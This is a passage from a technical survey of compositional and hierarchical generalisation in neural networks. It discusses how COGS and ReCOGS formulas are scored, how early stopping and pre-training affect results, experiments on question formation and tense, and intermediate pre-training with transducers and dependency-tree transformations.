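- `*table(x4); cake(x1) AND cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The two formulas have the same numbers in the same positions. A network that has learned the first only has to substitute different words to produce the second, which is close to lexical generalisation. The 82.7% is therefore good evidence that a Transformer can represent modified subjects, but not that it can generalise to them from modified objects. With `acl` instead of `nmod`, the average falls to 24.7% and has a wide confidence interval (95% CI 11.8 to 37.6%).

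### Random names and Semantic Exact Match

The revised benchmark, also called ReCOGS, breaks the link between variables and word positions. It replaces each number with a random one and uses the same replacement throughout a formula. "A zebra needed to walk" might become:

`zebra(31); need(8) AND agent(8, 31) AND xcomp(8, 52) AND walk(52) AND agent(52, 31)`

Here `xcomp` links the needing to the walking, and 31 appears twice as an agent because the same zebra does both. Each training example comes in five versions with different numbers. The training data also includes the joined sentences, fronted objects and filler words.

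Exact match cannot be used for such formulas, because no model could guess the random numbers in the reference. Wu, Manning and Potts replace it with Semantic Exact Match, which counts an output as right if its variables can be renamed one-to-one to produce the same set of terms as the reference, in any order. Suppose the reference for "A cat smiled" is `cat(1); smile(2) AND agent(2, 1)`. The output `cat(46); smile(7) AND agent(7, 46)` is right, because 46 can become 1 and 7 can become 2. The output `cat(46); smile(7) AND agent(7, 12)` is wrong, because 46 and 12 would both have to become 1.

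The lenient score in SLOG has the same purpose but takes less computation. It sorts the terms and then renumbers the variables. It can mark a correct formula as wrong when two terms begin alike, as in the formula for "Emma said that Noah said that the cat danced", because the original numbers then affect the sorting. Semantic Exact Match avoids this by checking all possible renamings.

Random names made the task harder. On modified subjects, the Transformer averaged 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%. When Wu, Manning and Potts restored the position-based numbers and kept the other revisions, both networks improved significantly across the benchmark. Bruns later measured about 20% on modified subjects with a Transformer on the version with position-based numbers. Numbering by position thus hinders a network when a phrase appears in a new position, but it also helps, because the network can get a variable's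 name from the sentence instead of having to look back through its own output for the name it used.

### Is it fair to expect the general rule?

If modifiers appear only on objects in the training data, a learner may have reason to conclude that they occur only there. *ReCOGS*, by Wu, Manning and Potts, argues this by noting that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for instance in case marking, and that learners presumably discover some of these differences from what they never hear. The paper therefore suggests that the test of modified subjects may be unfair, because even an ideal learner would not necessarily arrive at the intended rule. This notion of fairness comes from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019).

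SLOG's 100 free-standing phrases, such as "the cat on the table", add some evidence for that rule and include modifiers with low variable numbers. Even so, Li and colleagues found that both the Transformer trained from scratch and T5 almost always failed on subjects with a prepositional phrase. Their score ignores how variables are numbered, so wrong numbers alone cannot explain these failures. However, a hundred phrases among 32,755 training examples may be too few for a model to learn the rule, and none of them is followed by a verb.

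Kim and Smolensky (2024) reject the premise of the objection in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*. They argue that a test of inductive bias needs training data that fits more than one rule. In their view, the COGS test lacked evidence that people choose the general rule after equally narrow experience, so they ran an experiment to test this.

Their artificial language has five nouns for shapes, two verbs and one adjective. The verb comes first and the adjective follows its noun, unlike in English. Adult English speakers watched short videos, such as a square hitting a blue circle, and learned to describe them from 20 examples in which only grammatical objects had the adjective. They then described new videos, some of which required the adjective on the subject. The analysis covers only participants who described all the repeated training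 videos correctly.

In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". The 26 of 68 learners who were successful put it on the subject in 88% of the cases that required it. They might have carried this habit over from English, so in the second experiment the adjective meant that the shape cracked from the collision. English has no construction in which an adjective describes such a result for the subject of a transitive verb. The 55 of 112 learners who were successful still extended the adjective to subjects 68% of the time, and 27 of them did so consistently.

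This is good evidence that adults prefer the general rule, which makes it a reasonable target for models. But the human task was easier because a one-word adjective does not put a second noun between the subject and the verb, and the verb in this language comes before both the subject and the adjective. Participants therefore never had to choose between "cake" and "table", the choice that misleads Transformers. They also had decades of experience with a language that allows modifiers almost anywhere, while a network trained from scratch has only the benchmark's training data.

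### Formulas without variables

The variable-free notation that raised the pre-trained models' scores on deep recursion avoids numbering altogether, because its brackets show how the parts of a formula belong together. It represents "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and "The cake on the table burned" like this:

- `eat(agent=Noah, theme=*cake(nmod.on=*plate))`
- `burn(theme=*cake(nmod.on=*table))`

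The modified phrase is now one unbroken piece of the formula and has the same form in both sentences, unlike in the format with variables.

The variable-free format loses some of the meaning. It turns "A zebra needs to walk" into `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Nothing links the two zebras, so the formula would also fit a situation in which one zebra needs another to walk. In the original format, both roles have the same variable. *ReCOGS* adds that the variable-free format cannot represent "A zebra saw itself" or "Every zebra ate its meal", and argues that a benchmark should not avoid one of the deepest problems in interpreting language.

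The ambiguity causes no errors within SLOG, because Li and colleagues excluded sentences that contain the same noun twice. A repeated noun in a formula therefore always refers to one individual. But a model can then write "zebra" again without keeping track of which zebra it is, so a high score is weak evidence that it can keep track of individuals. Li and colleagues recommend the original format for this reason.

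The output format explains most of the difference between two published scores for T5-base on SLOG. Li and colleagues report 40.6%, while *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, which uses T5 as a baseline for a further pre-training method, reports 77.6%. Two other scores from the SLOG study help separate the causes.

| Study | Format | Scoring | T5-base |
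|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | with variables | exact match | 23.4% |
| Li and colleagues | with variables | ignores order and numbering | 40.6% |
| Li and colleagues | variable-free | exact match | 72.7% |
| *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases* | variable-free | ignores order | 77.6% |

With the training settings held constant, the variable-free format raised T5's score from 40.6% to 72.7%, which accounts for 32 of the 37 points. The other five could come from several other differences in the later study. It deleted the `nmod` label from the formulas, averaged ten runs instead of five, and chose its training settings using about 10% of the generalisation data, which gives a model some indirect benefit from the test.

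The scoring probably matters most, though. On questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?", T5 scored 48.4% in the earlier variable-free experiment and 99.2% in the later one. This question type accounts for three of the five points. With variables, T5's score on the same questions also rose from 47.2% to 98.5% when Li and colleagues stopped penalising differences in order and numbering. T5 had apparently parsed these questions correctly in both studies but listed the roles in a different order from the reference.

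The format does not help every model. On subjects with a prepositional phrase, T5's score rose from 0.8% to 73.2% and LLaMA's from 28.9% to 93.4%, but the Transformer trained from scratch reached only 0.2%. A model seems to need both a notation that keeps the phrase intact and earlier exposure to such phrases as units.

### When training stops

Low scores can also come from how researchers train a network. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a Transformer's accuracy on COGS from the original 35% to 81% without adding any linguistic structure. Most of the gain came from training for longer.

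Kim and Linzen used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once results on the development set stop improving. That set resembles the training data, so a network soon does nearly perfectly on it, while its accuracy on the generalisation set may still be rising. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original program, changed nothing else, and got 65% on the generalisation set. In some of their own runs, early stopping would have ended training before the network reached half its final accuracy.

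A Transformer adds a vector for each word to a vector for its position, and the relative size of the two also affects what it learns. Accuracy on COGS was 62% with no adjustment, 78% with larger word vectors and 80% with smaller position vectors. All three versions scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, so the differences did not show up on the development set.

Position encoding made the biggest difference on SCAN. Standard Transformers encode each token's absolute position, whereas Csordás and colleagues encoded the distance between tokens, known as relative position. When training included outputs of up to 26 actions, this raised accuracy on longer outputs from 29% to 61%, and to 100% in a network that also used the same weights in every layer. On the original length split, where training stops at 22 actions, both kinds of network reached only 20%. About 80% of that test set consists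 of combinations missing from training, and handling length better does not teach a network those combinations. On COGS, Wu, Manning and Potts found no benefit from relative positions.

According to the scores collected in *ReCOGS*, the improved Transformer that scored 81% overall got 95% of the lexical items right and 0% on each of the three structural types. Better training removed much of the apparent weakness in lexical generalisation but none of the structural failure. Li and colleagues used the improved settings for their Transformer, so early stopping does not explain the low scores on SLOG either.

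Such tuning is a methodological problem on COGS, which has no development set for generalisation. Csordás and colleagues had to look at the test items to learn that longer training helped, and they recommend that future benchmarks include a separate set for tuning.

### What pre-training gives away

Pre-training can inflate scores. The COGS training data has "hedgehog" only as a subject, but T5's pre-training text almost certainly includes sentences about people seeing, liking and feeding hedgehogs, so the word is not new to T5 as an object. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) removed this earlier exposure in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. They replaced the held-out words either with invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pre-training text, or with new tokens whose vectors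 T5 had never used.

T5 scored 83% on the full generalisation set with the real words, 64 to 69% with invented strings, and 32% or 6% with new tokens, depending on how their vectors were initialised. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had substantially overestimated pre-trained models. They also wrote a control set that uses the held-out words in the same roles as in training, such as "hedgehog" as the subject of a new sentence. The table compares this set with the lexical part of the generalisation set.

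| Held-out words | New roles | Familiar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random vectors | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New tokens, average of existing vectors | 7.0% | 37.9% |

The control showed that T5 did no worse with the invented strings in new roles than in familiar ones, so the drop reflects trouble with the strings themselves, which T5 has to read and write in several pieces. The results with new tokens are stronger evidence of a failure to generalise. When those tokens had random vectors, T5 got 79.3% right in familiar roles but less than half that share in new ones.

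The cause may still lie in the new tokens' vectors. A version of the smaller T5 with no pre-training scored 75% on the generalisation set with new tokens, compared with 28% for the fully pre-trained version. Scores did not fall steadily with more pre-training, since a model pre-trained on 100 million tokens scored 79%. In an untrained network every word starts with a random vector, so the new ones do not stand out. They do stand out in a pre-trained network, where a single training example may not be enough to make the network treat them like other nouns. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) also found that replacing the test words drastically lowered the scores of pre-trained models but not of the others.

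Pre-training does more than make a model familiar with the words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pre-trained only on other languages or on program code also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. This paper is also the source of the training program and the 83% score. Models pre-trained this way had little chance to learn the English words in the tests, so they must have learned something more general about sequences with an internal structure. Pre-training on protein sequences, however, mostly made results worse.

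### Reading a low or a high score

The invented-word method cannot be applied to structures, because any modified subject will resemble ones found in English text. A pre-trained model may therefore succeed on modified subjects partly because it has seen many of them. Its failures are more informative. T5 had seen such subjects in its training text, yet it scored 0.8% on them when the output formula used variables and 73.2% when it did not, so its difficulty lay largely in writing the formula.

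The failure on modified subjects is more robust for the Transformer trained from scratch. It persisted with longer training, with a score that ignores numbering, with free-standing phrases, and with the variable-free format. Accuracy rose substantially above zero only when the training sentences placed modified phrases before the verb. The low score is sound evidence that this network does not extend modifiers from objects to subjects by itself, though the participial experiment shows that it can handle modified subjects after more direct training.

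A reviewer of *ReCOGS* worried that researchers might keep reformatting the formulas just to raise scores. Wu, Manning and Potts reply that this is harmless, and perhaps instructive, as long as the new formulas have exactly the same truth conditions as the old ones. The highest scores on modified subjects do not meet that standard, because LLaMA's 93.4% comes from a format that can lose meaning and the LSTM's 88.7% comes from training data with new kinds of sentence.

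## Training data that fit two rules: tests of hierarchical generalisation

COGS scores do not show whether a network that fails on "The cake on the table burned" has learned too narrow a rule, or has learned the right rule but cannot write a formula in an unfamiliar order. Experiments in which a network turns statements into questions come closer to isolating the choice of rule, because most of the output is copied from the input and a single word usually shows which rule the network has learned.

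### Two rules for questions and two for verbs

English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit this example:

- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause.

Both rules also turn "The newts do see my yak who does fly" into "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Their outputs differ when a relative clause modifies the subject, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first auxiliary, "don't", belongs to the relative clause.

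| Rule | Auxiliary that moves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | don't | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |
| Hierarchical | do | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this kind but all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on phrase structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to five generally moved the right auxiliary, and their mistakes never fitted a non-hierarchical rule.

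McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used this contrast to test seq2seq networks in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*. In some training examples the network turns a statement into a question, and in the others it copies the statement unchanged. A marker at the end of the input shows which task applies. The training questions never have a relative clause on the subject, so they fit both rules. The copied statements do include such clauses, so the network has already processed sentences like the one about the zebras.

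Their second task, tense reinflection, changes a past-tense sentence to the present. English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must use the rest of the sentence to choose between "swims" and "swim" when it replaces "swam". For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule (the verb agrees with its subject) gives "My zebra by the yaks swims", while the linear rule (the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it) gives "My zebra by the yaks swim". In the training examples that require the present tense, both nouns call for the same verb form.

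McCoy and colleagues measured full-sentence accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. On the held-out questions they scored only the first word, because most networks cut sentences short or confused similar words. The networks nearly always began with one of the two auxiliaries in the statement, so a score near 0% means a network followed the linear rule. For tense, the corresponding score is the share of main verbs with the right form. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper on question formation, instead averages the probability a model assigns to the main clause's auxiliary.

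A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because a third rule that needs no phrase structure also gives the right answer for every type of sentence in the question test. This rule moves the second auxiliary if "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, and otherwise moves the first. A perfect score therefore rules out the simple linear rule but doesn't prove that a network represents sentences as trees.

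### Recurrent networks and networks with trees

McCoy and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control what they keep in memory. Some of the networks had attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's output for each word. Attention by location selects positions without using the encoder's outputs there, while attention by content uses those outputs. The table gives median first-word accuracy on the held-out questions over 100 runs.

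| Network | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | – | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The simple network without attention has no score because it failed even on familiar sentences. The other networks' scores differ widely, though none has phrase structure built into its design. One cause seems to be how easily each network can count. A GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while an LSTM can let them grow, which makes it easier to track word positions. When McCoy and colleagues removed this limit from the GRU with attention by location, its score fell from 78% to 54%. When they added a limit to the matching LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%.

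A preference for the hierarchical rule in questions did not extend to the tense task. Every recurrent network that had learned the tense task scored between 0% and 4% on the task's held-out sentences. If the GRU's 78% on questions came from a general bias towards hierarchical rules, that bias should appear in both tasks.

Only one network followed the hierarchical rule for both questions and verbs. Its encoder combined words in the order given by the correct syntax tree, and its decoder also built the output along a tree. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on verbs, and it got 69% of the held-out questions entirely right, while the other networks got almost none. The same network learned the linear rule perfectly when the training questions required it, so trees do not force the hierarchical rule. When the correct trees were replaced with ones that always branched to the right, the scores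 fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU scored 35% and 0% when brackets were added to its text to mark the phrases.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that learning syntax as people do may require a network with syntactic structure built in. The result on verbs is the better evidence for this, because the tree for "My zebra by the yaks swims" does not indicate the verb's ending. In the question task, the tree of the correct output has a place for "don't" inside the relative clause, which may reveal part of the answer. One network with an ordinary encoder and a tree decoder began 90% of the held-out questions correctly, although its full-sentence accuracy on familiar sentences was 0%.

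### Transformers trained from scratch

Transformers at first seemed to generalise even more linearly. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer Transformers on both tasks. Their median first-word accuracy on questions was 0.03%, with almost no variation between runs. The Transformers also followed the linear rule for tense and on a negation task. Given sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they inserted "not" in the first clause instead of the main one.

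A fourth task used logical formulas. Its training data included modified subjects and reflexive pronouns such as "himself", but never both in one sentence. For "The boy by the king sees himself", the Transformers mostly wrote that the boy sees the king. They had learned from training sentences with modified subjects to connect the verb to "boy", but they linked "himself" to the nearest noun. Evidently, learning to connect a verb to its subject across a modifier did not teach them to do the same for a reflexive pronoun. LSTMs without attention did better, with a median of 65.8%.

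Kharitonov and Chaabouni reached the opposite conclusion with a much smaller task. They trained networks on just four strings, each with a middle letter between two blocks of four identical letters:

- `aaaabaaaa` gives `b`
- `aaaaaaaaa` gives `a`
- `bbbbabbbb` gives `a`
- `bbbbbbbbb` gives `b`

A network might output the middle letter (the hierarchical rule) or the fifth letter (the linear rule). For the new string `aaabaaa`, the hierarchical rule gives `b` and the linear rule gives `a`. Of 100 Transformers, 69 followed the hierarchical rule on every test string and none followed the linear rule. All the convolutional networks followed the linear rule on every test string. LSTMs with attention followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in 30% of runs, and LSTMs without attention did so in 5%.

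Counting only perfect runs can hide a weaker preference, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured description length. They retrained a network step by step on the answers a rule gives, and added up how improbable each new answer was under the network's predictions before training on it. A lower total means the network learns the rule more easily. For LSTMs without attention, the total was 31 under the hierarchical rule and 62 under the linear one, so these networks favoured the hierarchical rule even though few followed it perfectly.

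They attribute the conflict with McCoy and colleagues to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They mostly used a rate of 0.5, while the earlier study used 0.1. Their results only partly support this explanation, because their LSTMs without dropout showed no clear preference, whereas those of McCoy and colleagues strongly preferred the linear rule. The tasks also differ in a more basic way. A network can solve the letter task by choosing whichever letter occurs only once, if there is one, which requires neither nesting nor finding the middle, so the 69% is weak evidence that Transformers prefer hierarchical rules for language.

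### Help from other tasks and from pre-training

Children learn questions along with the rest of the language, so evidence for phrase structure in other sentences might help them. Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, tested this idea by training GRUs on several transformations at once. The examples for one task fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, while those for a second task fit only one. The tasks were forming questions, changing tense and forming short passives. A short passive leaves out the original subject, so "Our yak does amuse her walrus" becomes "Her walrus is amused". For passives, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase.

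Adding passives that followed the hierarchical rule to the training data raised full-sentence accuracy on held-out questions by 31 percentage points compared with training on questions alone. The gain was usually smaller for other pairs of tasks, and none of them made the networks follow the hierarchical rule consistently. Adding the tense task raised accuracy on questions by 14 points, but the hierarchical version had no advantage over the linear one, so the greater variety of sentences probably helped regardless of the rule.

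Direct evidence worked better. Mulligan and colleagues added held-out questions to the training data and averaged the results over all the second tasks. Five such questions raised first-word accuracy from 36% to 47%, and 1,000 raised it to about 91%. Accuracy on verbs rose more slowly, from 8% to only 17% after 100 examples.

Pre-training had a larger effect than joint training. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, on questions and passives that fitted both rules. The table shows how often each model moved the right auxiliary or noun in the held-out sentences.

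| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

Model size does not explain the difference. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones and trained for up to 500 passes through the data, no model exceeded 50% on any task, even at its best point in training.

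The answers might have been in the models' pre-training data. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 pairs with two auxiliaries, all of which fitted both rules. From the frequency of relative clauses on subjects, they estimated that mT5 had been trained on about two pairs that could distinguish the rules. But the models had probably been trained on many questions with a relative clause on the subject, without the matching statement, and could favour the hierarchical output because it resembles those questions. Mueller and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because the models also made ungrammatical mistakes, such as leaving a second copy of the auxiliary in its original position.

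T5 scores 87% here but 0% on modified subjects in COGS. It can pick out the main clause's auxiliary across a relative clause, but it cannot write a formula whose parts come in an order missing from the fine-tuning data. In the question task, everything after the first word is the statement with one word removed, so a good score shows which rule a model applies but is little evidence that it can build an unfamiliar output.

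### Longer training and a different objective

The early results on Transformers depended on how researchers trained them. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the models had become perfect on familiar sentences. When early stopping would have ended training, average accuracy on held-out items was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs. By the end it had reached about 80%, and several runs were almost perfect. Murty and colleagues call this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for when a network begins to generalise long after fitting its training data.

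The number of layers also mattered. Among networks with two to ten layers, those of intermediate depth succeeded most often and scored highest on a measure of internal tree structure. Earlier studies had used Transformers with one to three layers or with twelve. Murty and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures mainly to stopping training too early and partly to depth.

But their networks also differed from the earlier ones in being language models, which treat the statement and the question as one text and learn to predict every word of it, while a seq2seq network learns to predict only the question. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared these two objectives and three others, training for equally long with each. Only language modelling gave high accuracy on all five of their tasks, with averages of about 75% on questions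 and on tense. The seq2seq Transformers did well only on tense, and Ahuja and colleagues suspect that even there the networks had not learned the hierarchical rule. Changing the number of layers, the number of attention heads or the size of the vectors did not raise the seq2seq networks' score on questions to that of the language models.

So longer training alone is not enough. The training objective had the same effect on GRUs, which learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models but not when trained as seq2seq networks.

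A likely reason is that learning to predict the statement teaches a model about phrase structure. To predict "does" in "My walrus by the yaks does read", a language model has to make the verb agree with the singular "walrus" and ignore the plural "yaks". A seq2seq decoder reproducing the same sentence can copy "does" from the input. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one intermediate design, a single decoder trained to predict only the question, also succeeded in three of five runs when it had twelve layers.

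Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general account based on simplicity. The linear rule is simpler if a model only has to choose the first word of a question, but a model that has to predict whole sentences may need fewer rules if it uses phrases. For one of their agreement tasks, they wrote linear and phrase-based grammars and scored each by how compact it was and how well it fitted the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the phrase-based grammar scored higher, but not in one case where the linear grammar did. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, but it fits the finding that the training objective matters.

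### The part of the data that is not ambiguous

In all these experiments with questions, the training data also included statements to copy. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed only the statements and trained 50 language models on each version of the data.

When the training data had no copied statements, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. The result was the same when the copied statements had relative clauses only on objects. When every copied statement had a relative clause on the subject, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. All the models were perfect on the kinds of sentence they had seen in training.

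This changes what the earlier results can show about inductive bias. The training questions favour neither rule, but the rest of the dataset contains evidence about phrase structure, and Transformers trained as language models use it. Their preference for the hierarchical rule therefore depends on sentences such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", even if the model only has to copy them, and is not built into the architecture.

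Experiments on tense gave a similar result. When only 5% of the training sentences had a relative clause modifying the subject, most models did worse than chance on held-out sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most models came to succeed on both kinds of modifier.

When Qin and colleagues combined training statements that favoured different rules, accuracy on held-out questions rose and fell during training in many runs, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the held-out questions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied this two-peaked pattern by training 80 networks per setting, varying network size and the mix of sentences. With such a pattern, an average of 75% may mean that most networks learned the hierarchical rule fully and the rest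 did not learn it at all. Studies with five or ten runs, including most of those above, can easily misjudge these proportions.

Both rules can also exist within one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a half-trained language model that got 30% of the held-out questions right and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that decide which earlier words to use. One selection of heads got 100% of the held-out questions right, and another got 0% but still handled familiar questions perfectly. They found the first selection using 100 held-out questions. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, which suggests that it didn't simply teach the model the answer. Both sets of heads remained in the model for most of its training. When the training data included 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule fits, Ahuja and colleagues could no longer find any selection that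 followed the linear rule.

Variety in syntax trees matters here, as variety in verbs did in SCAN. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements at 50,000 and changed the number of different syntax trees among them. With fewer than 5 trees, models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen in training but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably followed the rule.

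### Later models and prompts

A network can also be given a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested phrases. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) compared Transformers with and without one. On English questions, the plain Transformer preferred the hierarchical rule when only part of the output was scored, but the linear rule when all of it was. At least one version with a stack preferred the hierarchical rule on both measures. All the Transformers, including the plain one, followed the hierarchical rule for German questions and for passives, and the linear rule for tense in sentences with "do". McCoy and colleagues' standard for a general hierarchical bias requires the same preference across tasks, so even the versions with a stack do not meet it.

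Researchers have also given such tasks to large language models through examples in a prompt, without changing the weights. Mueller, Webson, Petty and Linzen concluded in *In-context learning generalizes, but not always robustly* (2024) that success on syntax varies under this method. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still uses questions, passives and tense as test tasks for a large language model, with adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses modifying both subjects and objects. Because such a model has already been trained on vast amounts of English, its answers can show which rule it applies but not which rule a Transformer would have learned without that pretraining.

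## Learning syntactic transformations from a hundred examples

Training a network on passives as well as questions made it more likely to learn the hierarchical rule for questions, but the researchers had to pick the extra task by hand. A program can instead generate thousands or millions of artificial transformations for a model to practise on. If these are similar enough to a real transformation, the model should then need only a few examples to learn the real one. This practice stage, called intermediate pre-training, comes between general pre-training and fine-tuning on the target task.

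This method gets its inductive bias from the choice of practice tasks and leaves the network's design unchanged. Matthias Lindemann, Alexander Koller and Ivan Titov have tried it with two families of tasks: rewriting strings symbol by symbol, and rearranging sentences according to their syntax trees.

### Practising on finite-state transducers

Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *SIP*, started with finite-state transducers, which are simple machines that read one string and write another. SIP stands for "Simulation-Induced Prior". A transducer has a fixed number of states, and its transitions specify what to write and which state to enter next after reading a given symbol. This one deletes leading zeros from numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2:

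| Current state | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | nothing | A |
| A | 1 | 1 | B |
| A | 2 | 2 | B |
| B | 0 | 0 | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | B |
| B | 2 | 2 | B |

The machine starts in state A. Given 0010, it skips the first two zeros, writes 1 and enters state B, where it copies the last zero, so the output is 10. The machine has no memory except its current state, which here records whether it has passed the leading zeros.

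The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) describes the training. A program generated 40,000 random transducers with up to four states, and five pairs of input and output strings for each. The model was the small version of ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads text byte by byte. Each training example contained a description of the transducer followed by the input string, and the model learned to produce the transducer's output.

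The description has one vector for each transition, so the machine above would need six. Each vector combines learned codes for the two states, the symbol read, the symbol written, and whether the machine may stop in the next state. After this training, the model gave the correct output for new transducers of the same kind 98% of the time.

Real tasks come without such a description, so for fine-tuning Lindemann replaced it with 50 tunable vectors. These vectors start as an average of descriptions from the practice stage, and training adjusts them to fit the new task's examples. Adjusting only the vectors worked badly on tasks unlike the practice ones, so fine-tuning also updates the rest of the network, at a lower learning rate.

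### What the transducers taught the model

Lindemann tested the model on new transducers with four states, training it only on pairs of strings. One test required passing through a state more often than in training, and another required new combinations of transitions. With the machine above, for instance, the training data might contain no number in which 2 follows leading zeros, and the model would still have to turn 0021 into 21. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five transducers.

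| Intermediate pre-training | More repetitions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Same string pairs, no descriptions | 42.6 | 44.9 |
| Separately learned vectors for each transducer | 61.3 | 57.3 |
| SIP | 94.8 | 73.1 |
| SIP, fine-tuned without the tunable vectors | 84.9 | 61.1 |

SIP's median on new combinations was 93.3%, but one unusually hard transducer lowered its average. The string pairs alone hardly helped, so the benefit depended on combining them with a statement of the rule that produced them.

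The acquired bias did not extend to strings of every length. The practice strings had at most 35 symbols. After fine-tuning on strings of up to 15 symbols, SIP scored 69.4% on strings of 40 to 70 symbols but only 3.4% on those of 90 to 110. Further practice with strings of up to 110 symbols raised these scores to 92.8% and 81.5%. Joining training sentences similarly improved results on nested clauses in COGS.

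SIP also helped with real data. On 19 text-editing tasks, such as shortening "Jane Doe" to "J. Doe", it raised average accuracy after five examples from 45.7% to 91.9%. The version with separately learned vectors did slightly better, at 94.5%, so explicit descriptions were not essential for these tasks.

The evidence is weaker for a task in which the model learned from 100 examples to predict how written words are pronounced in a language with little data. Average accuracy over seven languages rose from 14.8% to 30.6%, but a model trained beforehand only to delete repeated characters reached 26.1%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on transducers.

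Transducers suit spelling and text editing better than sentence structure, because they have a fixed number of states and so cannot keep track of phrases nested arbitrarily deep.

### From a syntax tree to a new string

In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, the same three authors replaced transducers with transformations of dependency trees. They call the new method STEP, for "Syntactic Transformation Enhanced Pre-training". In a dependency tree, every word except one depends on another word, its head, and a label names the relation between them. "Mary saw a cat" has three relations:

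- "Mary" is the subject of "saw" (`nsubj`).
- "cat" is the object of "saw" (`obj`).
- "a" is the determiner of "cat" (`det`).

A transformation assigns one of 14 operations to each relation. Every operation joins two pieces of text, but a verb can have many dependents, so a program first unfolds the tree into a binary one, where pieces join two at a time. It works from the bottom up. For each head, it adds the dependents on the left, starting with the nearest, and then those on the right in the same way:

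1. "a" and "cat" join under `det`.
2. "Mary" and "saw" join under `nsubj`.
3. "Mary saw" and "a cat" join under `obj`.

The program then carries out the operation for each relation, again from the bottom up. CONCAT leaves the two pieces in order, and REV swaps them. BRACKET writes the piece that contains the head, followed by the dependent and its label in brackets. The table shows the result for six assignments.

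| `det` | `nsubj` | `obj` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCAT | CONCAT | CONCAT | `Mary saw a cat` |
| CONCAT | CONCAT | REV | `a cat Mary saw` |
| CONCAT | CONCAT | BRACKET | `Mary saw ( obj a cat )` |
| CONCAT | BRACKET | REV | `a cat saw ( nsubj Mary )` |
| REV | REV | REV | `cat a saw Mary` |
| BRACKET | BRACKET | BRACKET | `saw ( nsubj Mary ) ( obj cat ( det a ) )` |

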